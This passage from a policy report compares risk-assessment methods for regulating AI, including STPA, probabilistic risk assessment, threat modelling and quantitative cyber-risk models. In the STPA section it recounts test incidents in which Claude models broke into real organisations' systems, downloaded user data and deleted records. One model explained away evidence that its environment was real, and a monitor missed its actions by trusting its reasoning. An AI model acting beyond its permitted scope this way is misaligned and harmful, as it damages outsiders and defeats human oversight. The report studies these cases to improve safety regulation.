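STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) sets out. (STPA manuals call these states "hazards", although they are a step closer to harm than a capability or a design flaw.) They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives and receives commands, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether harm could result from omitting it, giving it in the wrong situation, giving it too early or too late, or continuing it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for possible causes of these problems, such as missing feedback or a controller with an inaccurate model of the situation.

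Incidents that Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026 show what this adds. In four cybersecurity tests, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. One model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Their task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic has switched off its usual misuse filters for such tests to measure what its models can do.

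The loss to prevent is damage to outsiders. The dangerous state is one in which an AI model with orders to attack can reach systems outside the exercise. The human controllers were Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests, and three of their commands went wrong. The last column lists practices from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these practices.

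| Command | What went wrong | Why | Practice since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the test | Tests began with an open internet connection | The two companies misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection | Verify the isolation before every evaluation |
| Set the limits | No prompt stated which systems were in scope | The prompts relied on the false statement that there was no internet access | List permitted targets and phrase limits as instructions |
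| Stop the test | Staff did not step in during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours | No live monitor was checking for contact with outside systems | Monitor each run live and end it if it leaves the permitted scope |

An analyst starting with a fault tree might have traced the incidents to the open connection and stopped there. The control structure shows why nothing else compensated for it. The prompts set no boundary and nobody watched the runs because everyone assumed the environment was sealed. Anthropic later acknowledged it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Feedback also arrived months late. One incident happened in January and others in April, but according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The two affected organisations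 it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

The AI model is also a controller, because it chooses its actions based on its own representation of the situation. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had received false information. By September it had revised this view, and it now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

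Experiments led to this change. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. It kept taking offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the older model went ahead much less often. The same unsafe action had different causes in the two models. Clearly stating the scope of the exercise might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 also needed changes to its training or a control that did not depend on its judgement.

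The incidents also include a real case similar to that of the dispatcher who defers to the AI system. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads transcripts after the event would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The same mistaken belief had disabled both the model's restraint and the monitor meant to catch unrestrained actions. Carlucci and colleagues expect people to be misled in a similar way when they review an AI agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. A regulator can ask a provider to test its monitors and reviewers both with and without the AI model's explanation.

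All of this relies on Anthropic's own account, though the company has given the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate the incidents. Drawing the right control structure is also easier after an accident than before.

Carlucci and colleagues tried the harder task of looking for dangerous gaps before any accident, using a model of a generic AI company that they built from public documents. They found that a command to shut down an AI agent can come too late, either because the company decides slowly or because the warning is waiting in a queue. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) also identifies timing as a particular difficulty, since AI can act much faster than the people who supervise it.

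Carlucci and colleagues found further gaps using two related methods. The published safety frameworks identify someone who can expand the use of an AI model inside the company before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. Controls can also become less effective without any single failure. A company may replace its AI model overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old one, or there may be more code changes than reviewers have time to check. A regulator could detect this by regularly asking for figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, or the number and age of exceptions to access rules. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details would help an attacker.

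STPA does not produce likelihoods. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because estimates from public information would have looked more solid than they were. They also warn that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different dangers. To treat ten companies alike, a regulator using STPA would need a common template for the control structure.

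### Estimates without failure records

Some decisions need a sense of likelihood. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to keep the nuclear industry's approach without relying on its failure statistics. They give two main reasons why classical fault trees fall short for AI. First, an AI model has no separable parts whose failure rates an analyst could combine. Second, it can fail in new ways, and an update can change its behaviour, so past failure rates may no longer apply.

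Assessors use a structured search for hazards instead of a parts list. They work through four categories: what the AI system can do, what specialised knowledge it has, what tools and access let it act, and which areas of life it could damage. For each item, they imagine it at the highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, such as planning a fraud well, and from incompetence, such as misreading a medical record. They can also consider pairs of items, since knowledge of software flaws is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

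The assessors then turn each danger into a risk scenario, working forwards from the AI system to the harm or backwards from the harm to the system. They estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, which accounts for the dependence that made the simple calculation for the emergency service misleading. Evidence can come from tests, past incidents or expert judgement. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, this would be partial evidence for the probability of one step.

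The team rates severity on six levels, from at least one death or $10 million in damage up to more than 500 million deaths, and likelihood on nine, most of which cover a factor of ten. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members first make their estimates separately, then compare their reasoning where they differ widely, and record the highest estimate remaining after the discussion. They also have to write down their assumptions and how much the result would change if an important one were wrong.

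Broad bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of several steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the whole scenario has a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range covers three likelihood bands, so a harm of at least 700 deaths could have a final risk level of 2, 3 or 4.

The conversion table also contains value judgements. An accident that kills 20 people and has a more than 1 in 10 chance of happening is rated level 5, while a catastrophe that kills 500 million is rated level 6 even if its chance is below 1 in 10 million. That ranking may be justified, but a public body would have to derive it from its mandate rather than copy it from a spreadsheet. The summary also reports only the highest level in each category, so a system with one level-5 scenario looks the same as a system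 with thirty.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different teams may get different results and that deeper assessments need time and scarce expertise. They offer shallower versions for organisations with less time or expertise. Their 2025 paper describes the workbook as an early version in initial user testing, so the strongest argument for the method so far is its design rather than a record of successful predictions.

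### Choosing a method for the decision

A narrow product, such as the emergency-call system, has a stated purpose, a known set of users and many similar cases to count. Most of the older methods need at least one of these.

| Method | Narrow product | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Good, if someone measures how safeguards fail together | Useful for one defined scenario, poor for overall risk |
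| Event tree | Good where later outcomes can be counted | Useful for following one incident type to its harm |
| Bow-tie | Good for explaining and checking barriers | Useful for one scenario at a time |
| FMEA | Good for the software and procedures around the AI model | Poor for the model itself, since it has no separable parts |
| HAZOP | Good where each step has a clear purpose | Poor for open-ended use, better for a fixed test procedure |
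| STPA | Good, especially where people supervise the system | Good for how a company tests, monitors and deploys the model |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' method | Often more than the product needs | Good for a broad first search, weak for exact estimates |

The shallow version of Wisakanto and colleagues' method is the most promising for deciding which systems to examine first. It covers dangers that nobody has yet observed, and its broad bands are precise enough to rank systems. A regulator should compare the written scenarios as well as the scores, because the summary leaves out so much.

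Safety methods can provide facts needed to classify an AI system under the law, though they can't settle the classification alone. Annex III of the AI Act lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk classification may argue that its system doesn't materially influence decisions because a dispatcher always makes the final one. A trial in which dispatchers missed half of the system's errors would be strong evidence against that argument.

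A regulator can check much of a provider's own risk assessment using a bow-tie diagram and an STPA control structure. Both lead to questions that the provider can answer with documents or a test, such as who can stop the AI model, how long that takes, and whether two safeguards rely on the same information.

A fault tree with measured inputs is most valuable when a regulator wants to order a change or a withdrawal. In the invented example, dispatchers who defer to the AI system leave 500 urgent calls uncorrected. If the regulator made the provider halve the system's error rate, 250 would remain. If dispatchers instead had to record their own judgement before seeing the system's advice, and this brought their miss rate back to 10%, only 100 would remain. This procedural change would probably also cost less, so the regulator would find it hard to defend a withdrawal as necessary. The estimates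 of Wisakanto and colleagues are less suitable for supporting such orders, because a company could object that the assessors chose the highest figure on principle.

Setting general thresholds is the most difficult use. A regulator could set a maximum rate of uncorrected errors for emergency-call systems, because each service can count them. But numerical safety targets for general-purpose models would rely on totals even less certain than those the Lewis review criticised. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events that society considers unacceptable. STPA is a good source of such requirements. For example, a rule could forbid anyone from starting a cyberattack test before verifying that the environment is sealed. A regulator could set this rule without estimating how often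 AI models break out, and an inspector could check whether a company has followed it.

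## Which methods from security analysis can be reused?

Safety engineers can usually assume that failures are not deliberate. Strengthening a valve, for example, does not make the pump next to it more likely to break. But an attacker looks for the weakest route and may switch to another when a defender closes it. Records of past attacks show which routes attackers chose under the old defences, so they can mislead a regulator about what will happen under new ones.

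Security specialists have methods for dealing with such opponents. Most start with threat modelling, which Touzet and colleagues classify as the type of risk modelling that includes an adversary who wants to cause harm.

### Listing what an attacker could do

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave Microsoft's product teams six categories of threat, with initials that spell STRIDE, to check for when designing a product. A team draws a diagram of the system and works through the categories for each part. Microsoft later reported that people were much better at finding threats this way than by unstructured brainstorming. Each category corresponds to a property the system should have, as the table shows for software that ranks job applications.

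| Threat | Property at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone applies in another person's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | An outsider plants false records in the training data |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A recruiter denies having changed a ranking, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An applicant gets to see other people's CVs |
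| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of fake applications bring the software to a halt |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Text in a CV works as a command to the AI model |

The last example is specific to AI. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that ordinary software treats text from outsiders as data, while an AI model receives data and instructions in a single stream and may act on either.

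STRIDE helps protect a system from intruders. It would not reveal that the software ranks women lower for no good reason, because no attack is involved. It also fits badly when the attacker is an ordinary customer, such as a criminal who gets a chatbot's help with a fraud without breaking into it. Microsoft's newer guidance fills part of this gap by having teams also look for accidental misuse, such as users accepting wrong answers, and write down what the system must never do. A regulator could ask a provider for that list and test the product against it.

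MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers have behaved in real cases. MITRE's *Get Started* page separates tactics (why an attacker does something) from techniques (how they do it). Getting into a network is a tactic, and deceiving an employee by email is one technique for it. MITRE says users in 226 countries and territories contribute observations.

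The main benefit for a regulator is a shared vocabulary. If a provider labels its model evaluations with ATT&CK techniques and a national cybersecurity agency labels incidents the same way, the regulator can compare the two lists. Any technique that is common in incidents but missing from the evaluations is a gap in the provider's assessment, and the regulator can find it without estimating a probability. ATT&CK itself does not show how common a technique is or how much AI helps with it. Jackson and colleagues add that such frameworks assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly.

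ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. SecureFlag's *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends it for understanding how attackers compromise such systems in practice. A single risk scenario may need both catalogues. For example, criminals might first trick an AI model into helping them, which belongs in ATLAS, and then break into a hospital's server, which belongs in ATT&CK because the target is an ordinary computer.

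### Scoring flaws and losses

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a single software flaw from 0 to 10, based on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do with it. It helps people decide what to repair first. If a provider reports that an AI model found forty flaws, a regulator can use CVSS to check how severe they are, since the count alone doesn't distinguish trivial flaws from critical ones.

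But severity is only part of risk. A flaw that scores 9 on an isolated test machine may pose less risk than one that scores 6 on a hospital's main server. Jackson and colleagues also point out that CVSS and similar frameworks cannot keep up with fast-changing AI capabilities. Few people may be able to exploit a flaw in January, but by June anyone with a capable AI model may be able to, even though the flaw is the same.

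Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates losses in money from how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much a successful attack costs. FAIR calls the likelihood of success "vulnerability", but in CVSS that word means the flaw itself, so a regulator who uses both has to define the term each time.

Analysts using FAIR normally enter a range for each factor. With 50 to 200 attempts a year, a success rate of 1% to 4% and a cost of €200,000 to €5 million per success, the annual loss could be between €100,000 and €40 million. A Monte Carlo simulation draws values from these ranges thousands of times to estimate how likely each total is. According to Jackson and colleagues, simpler versions often treat the factors as independent. If badly defended hospitals also attract more attempts, high success rates and high numbers of attempts tend to occur together,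 and such a simulation understates the chance of a very bad year.

### When attackers change route

The same calculation with single, invented figures shows what happens when attackers react. Criminals use one provider's AI model in 100 attempts a year to extort money from hospitals. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs €1 million, so the expected loss is €2 million a year. Stricter refusals would cut the success rate on this route to 0.4%, which suggests an expected loss of €0.4 million a year and a saving of €1.6 million.

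But the criminals can also download an open model that gives them a 1.5% success rate. If all of them switch, the loss is €1.5 million and the refusals have saved only €0.5 million. If some criminals give up, which prevents 20 of the 100 attempts, and the rest switch, the loss is €1.2 million.

Now suppose that better security at the hospitals would cut the success rate to 1% whichever AI model the criminals use.

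| Measure | Loss if attackers stay | Loss if all attackers switch |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter refusals | €0.4 million | €1.5 million |
| Better hospital security | €1 million | €1 million |

Hospital security is the better measure if more than about 55% of attempts would move to the open model. The regulator therefore only needs to judge whether roughly half would switch, not forecast criminal behaviour exactly. The British reports of criminals using cheap open models in autumn 2026 suggest that many could. But the AI Office can't make hospitals improve their security, so another authority may have to take that measure. In that case the AI Office can still order the refusals, but it shouldn't credit them with the full €1.6 million.

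### Do attack probabilities mean anything?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) borrowed probabilistic risk assessment from the nuclear industry and applied it to terrorism. DHS usually calculated risk by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage). FAIR has much the same structure. Cox (2008) warned in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods using this formula may fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

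Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism, arguing that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, whether the threat is terrorism or a natural disaster. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can use the assessment. Suppose analysts rank five attacks by likelihood. Attackers might avoid the top two because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult. They would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong. Attackers who were unsure of their chances might instead choose whichever attack the analysts rated most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would turn out to be right.

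Keeping the assessment secret would not be enough, because attackers do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, so defenders expect B. But the attackers can find out beforehand whether B would work, and if it wouldn't, they try A. Spreading protection over both attacks saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 if all of it goes to B.

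A regulator that relies on incident reports should pay most attention to their example about past data, which again uses invented figures.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the first row only because skilled attackers usually chose it. Someone who saw only that row would strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushed skilled attackers towards B, they would succeed more often than before. An incident report should therefore record how skilled and well equipped the attackers seemed to be, as well as what they did.

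In a published letter, Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't account for facts that only the attackers know. They added that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is true, and the examples show that the formula can't be trusted in general, but they don't show how often it goes wrong in practice.

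Brown and Cox also relied on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that experts forecast political events no better than chance. That evidence looks weaker now, because some people in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments did much better than chance, mostly on questions about events within about a year.

Official reviewers largely agreed with the critics but kept the formula's structure. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council examined a DHS assessment of 28 biological agents, in which experts had supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices. The committee wrote that an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would instead describe what the attackers want, what they can do and see of the defences, and then work out which attack would suit them best. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment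 until DHS had corrected it.

Two years later, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break down a risk and organise information. But the reviewers found that only the department's methods for natural disasters were good enough to support decisions.

Analysts still have to guess the attackers' goals and knowledge to work out their best choice, and real attackers may choose badly. But the guesses are explicit, so an analyst can change one and see whether a different defence becomes the best. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) similarly argues that, although the overall risk is very uncertain with so few past cases, analysts can still compare options or answer narrow questions, such as how likely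 a border detector is to pick up a given level of radiation.

Whether regulators can estimate a rate of attacks depends largely on how many attackers there are. Insurers can price burglary because thousands of burglars produce a fairly steady total, even though each one chooses targets carefully. Extortion by hackers is common enough to treat in a similar way, at least until a new safeguard or AI model changes the attackers' options. Terrorist attacks with engineered pathogens have no such steady rate, and a regulator should be suspicious of any assessment that gives their probability to the nearest percentage point.

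### What a regulator can take over

STRIDE and ATT&CK are the easiest to reuse, because a regulator can use them to check a provider's assessment for gaps without estimating anything. FAIR is useful for comparing measures, as long as the provider calculates the loss twice, once with attackers staying on the same route and once with them moving to the best alternative. The difference between the two results shows how much the loss depends on the attackers' reaction.

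FAIR's average can be misleading for ranking the most severe risks. Microsoft's guidance rejects the usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood when a system is very large, because a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, for example human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. This is close to the "severity-first" reading of the AI Act. However, a regulator with many catastrophic scenarios to assess would still need some idea of how likely each one is to decide which to examine first.

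A regulator that has to justify an order can also calculate how many attacks a measure would have to stop to be worth its cost. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* finds that the increase in US security spending after 2001 would have to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, which makes the spending look excessive. In the hospital example, suppose stricter refusals cost €0.8 million a year, mainly because they also block legitimate security work. They would then have to prevent 0.8 successful attacks a year. They prevent 1.6 if the attackers stay and 0.5 if all of them switch, so they are worth their cost unless more than about 73% switch. Proportionality in EU law involves more than comparing costs, but the calculation shows the regulator and the company that they need to argue about how many attackers would switch.

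### What is missing

These methods work poorly without threat intelligence, meaning information about who is planning attacks, what they want and what they can do. Police forces, intelligence agencies and security firms hold most of it. The AI Office can request information from providers, but this power doesn't give it access to national intelligence agencies' files. Providers can see misuse on their own services, but nobody receives usage records when criminals run an open model on their own computers. The regulator therefore has the least information about locally run open models, which are the route attackers are most likely to switch to.

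Regulators also lack shared catalogues for harms other than cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects a large number of AI risks, but many of its entries overlap. It does not break an attacker's behaviour into standard steps as ATT&CK does. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, in *MITRE ATT&CK*, wrote their account of the catalogue's design partly for people who want to build similar ones in other technical fields. Three kinds of AI risk would be difficult to catalogue in this way:

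- **Biological attacks.** There are few real cases to learn from, and a detailed list of techniques could help an attacker, so access would have to be limited.
- **Manipulation.** Cases are plentiful, but investigators often can't tell whether a message changed anyone's mind, or where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.
- **Loss of control.** ATT&CK's tactics describe the aims of a deliberate intruder. They could cover the steps that Claude models took in Anthropic's test incidents, but not the biased reasoning and recklessness behind those steps.

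A catalogue of loss-of-control risks could start with such test incidents. For each one, it could record what the AI model was trying to do, what it got wrong about its surroundings, which safeguards failed and who noticed. Several companies have disclosed such cases, so a regulator could begin by asking all of them to report in the same format.

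## How do risk models built for AI turn test results into estimates of harm?

Researchers have begun building risk models that use test results to estimate how much an AI model changes the chance of success at each step of an attack. The most developed risk models cover cyberattacks, where the most records are available.

### What tests and uplift studies measure

Most model evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers can give to any AI model. Some cyber benchmarks consist of questions about security. Others consist of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text. The result is a score, such as 22 tasks solved out of 40, which includes no information about attackers, victims or losses.

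An uplift study compares how well people do something with and without AI. This comes closer to measuring risk, but the result depends heavily on what the AI is compared with. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe an experiment in which an AI system researched its targets and wrote them deceptive emails. About 54% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Emails written by human experts did about as well. The uplift was therefore large for a criminal who would otherwise send ordinary emails and close to zero for one who already had an expert.

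The same researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a defence, and it recognised 97.25% of phishing messages without raising a false alarm. If an email service blocked that share, and the messages that got through were no more convincing than the rest, about 1.5% of phishing messages sent would lead to a click.

Uplift studies are also expensive, and each covers only the AI model that the participants used. Some are impossible, since nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a controlled trial. Benchmarks are cheap and testers can repeat them for every new AI model, but someone then has to judge what a score means for a real attack.

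### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to make that judgement in six steps.

The analysts first choose risk scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones and favour attacks that have been common in the past or that AI is likely to make easier. Because they favour common attacks, they could miss new kinds. They accept this limitation for estimates that look about a year ahead, but a regulator should still ask which scenarios a provider left out.

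They then split each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They also break down the chance of success by the steps of the attack. Smaller steps are easier to match with a test and show where a safeguard would help. But if the steps are too small, experts may each imagine a different attack, and their combined estimates may not describe any of those attacks.

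The third step is to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This baseline comes from crime statistics, case reports and expert review. To check whether expert review works, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer, but a regulator could repeat it with its own reviewers with little effort.

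As an invented example of a baseline, suppose 50 criminal groups each try 20 times a year to lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. A group has to get into the network (probability 0.5), gain administrator rights (0.4), avoid detection (0.5) and lock the backups as well as the files (0.2). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked, so an attempt's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. With 1,000 attempts a year, that makes 20 successful attacks. If each costs €1 million, the yearly loss is €20 million.

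Next, the analysts pick a benchmark for each factor. It should be relevant to the task, accepted by researchers as sound, and hard enough that the best AI models still fail much of it. The analysts then rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five.

The fifth step uses expert elicitation to link the tasks to the attack. For example, experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to gain administrator rights if a given task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer alone again.

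Finally, the analysts turn each answer into a probability curve that peaks at the best guess. A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one used with FAIR, then draws values from these curves and multiplies them. Each round uses a single expert's curves, because someone who overrates AI at one step may well overrate it at the next. The result is a range for the yearly loss, which analysts can use to make statements such as "if an AI model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

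That range describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, so it doesn't show how bad a single year could be. An average of €20 million could mean €20 million every year or €2 billion once a century. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme cases separately, and a regulator responsible for large-scale harm should insist on it.

### How small changes and errors multiply

Suppose AI raises the success rate of each step in the ransomware example by a fifth, to 0.6, 0.48, 0.6 and 0.24. The chance of a successful attack rises from 2% to about 4.1%, and the yearly loss from €20 million to about €41 million. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack also rise by a fifth, the loss reaches about €72 million. A provider that checked each of these seven changes separately might consider all of them minor.

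Errors multiply in the same way. If the true chance of success is 2%, experts who overestimate every step by a fifth will arrive at 4.1%, and experts who underestimate every step by a fifth will arrive at 0.8%. Small errors at each step can therefore produce results that differ by a factor of five. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but a shared mistake, such as assuming that small companies install security updates quickly, may push several estimates in the same direction.

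Murray and colleagues' calculations, like simple versions of FAIR, leave out some links between factors, such as a higher success rate attracting more criminals. Adding factors to a model makes this problem harder. Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that going from five factors to ten raises the number of possible pairwise links from 10 to 45.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

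*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench covers 40 software flaws for which people had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485 (*BountyBench*, 2025).

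In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. An AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it much further. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase at the 2025 level, but AI didn't consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from the number of attackers, and in others from the success rate or the damage.

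Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and then revise them. The process can take up to a month of part-time work per risk model. The team therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and produce estimates for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

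In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates produced a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Estimates for the other eight scenarios may be too low for the same reason, although the human figures are not necessarily right either. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

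In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because Claude judged that AI tools of the time would slow skilled attackers down and partly because its ranges were much narrower than the baseline's. For quantities, the method calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline has a best guess of 100 attackers and a range of 50 to 1,000, the average is about 242. If Claude raises the best guess to 105 but gives a range of 90 to 120, the average falls to 105. The risk then appears to have more than halved, even though the best guess went up. A regulator should ask for the best guesses and ranges behind any average.

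Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They assume that defenders don't adapt and that attackers have full access to the AI model, so their estimates don't describe the safeguarded version that a provider sells. An analyst could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

Jackson and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that when AI is used to estimate the risks of AI, more capable models may notice what the estimates are for and bias them. A company could also object if a competitor's AI model supplied the figures in a case against it. A regulator might still use AI estimates to identify which factors matter most, and have its human experts focus on those.

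### When AI models outgrow the tests

The calculations of late 2025 used scores of 55% on Cybench for the best AI model and 12.5% on BountyBench for the best agent. Claude Mythos Preview has since solved all of Cybench on the first attempt, according to AI World. Anthropic had already called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

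It is less clear where the newest AI models stand on BountyBench, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page covers ten agents and only 28% of the possible agent-task pairs. But the 12.5% figure is almost certainly out of date, since AI models can now break into a defended network such as Zero Energy.

The top level of these risk models was meant to describe future AI models, but for the factors that depend on Cybench, current models already reach it. Any AI model that solves the whole benchmark gets the same estimate for those factors, however much better it is at real attacks. Analysts therefore have to choose harder tests and question the experts again. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, because AI models may soon solve even simulated networks that don't fight back. New tests can also become too easy quickly. Axios'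 *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes the statement in Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". If a regulator spent a month collecting expert estimates for each scenario, the benchmark could be obsolete before the work was finished.

### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network is a diagram of things that influence one another, with probabilities for those influences. Each point, or node, stands for something that can be in one of several states. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects how likely each state of the second is. For every node with incoming arrows, the analyst fills in a table of these probabilities.

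Suppose that whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on how good the message and the company's email filter are. The table might look like this, with invented figures.

| Chance that the employee opens the email | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 1% | 5% |
| Expert-level message | 5% | 25% |

If 30% of messages are expert-level and half of companies have a strong filter, the overall chance is the weighted average of the four cells, 6.6%. If a new AI model raises the share of expert-level messages to 80%, the chance rises to 12.6%. If every company then installed a strong filter, the chance would fall to 4.2%.

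The network also works backwards, from an effect to its likely cause. Under the original figures, expert-level messages account for 4.5 of the 6.6 percentage points, so an investigator who knows only that someone opened a malicious email can raise the probability that it was expert-level from 30% to 68%.

This table has four cells because two influences have two states each. Ten such influences would require 1,024 cells, and experts would have to estimate most of them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a simple network can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. Analysts can add a copy of the network for each month or year, but this multiplies the number of estimates.

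### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to set thresholds for cyber risk. They first reviewed the thresholds AI companies had published. Most were yes-or-no tests that relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Many compared a new AI model with existing ones, which could let risk grow steadily without any single release standing out. A few contained numbers, such as the AI company Magic's threshold of a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

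One proposal starts with a threshold stated in words, for example that AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up. Analysts break this down step by step into factors that can be measured. For phishing, these include how convincing and personal AI-written messages are, how much of an attack AI can automate, and how well filters and staff training work. Analysts use model evaluations to estimate some factors, and crime data, staff surveys and expert elicitation to estimate others.

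The final node could have four states, from "low" to "intolerable". A regulator might announce that it will investigate once the probability of "intolerable" exceeds, say, 10%. Each new test result or incident report would update that probability, so the regulator could see it approaching the threshold. The regulator could also find out which change would push it past the threshold soonest. What counts as "intolerable" and the choice of 10% would still be value judgements.

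This design has not yet produced results. The phishing example is meant to illustrate the method, so it shows which nodes a network could contain but gives no usable risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to convert evaluation results into probabilities.

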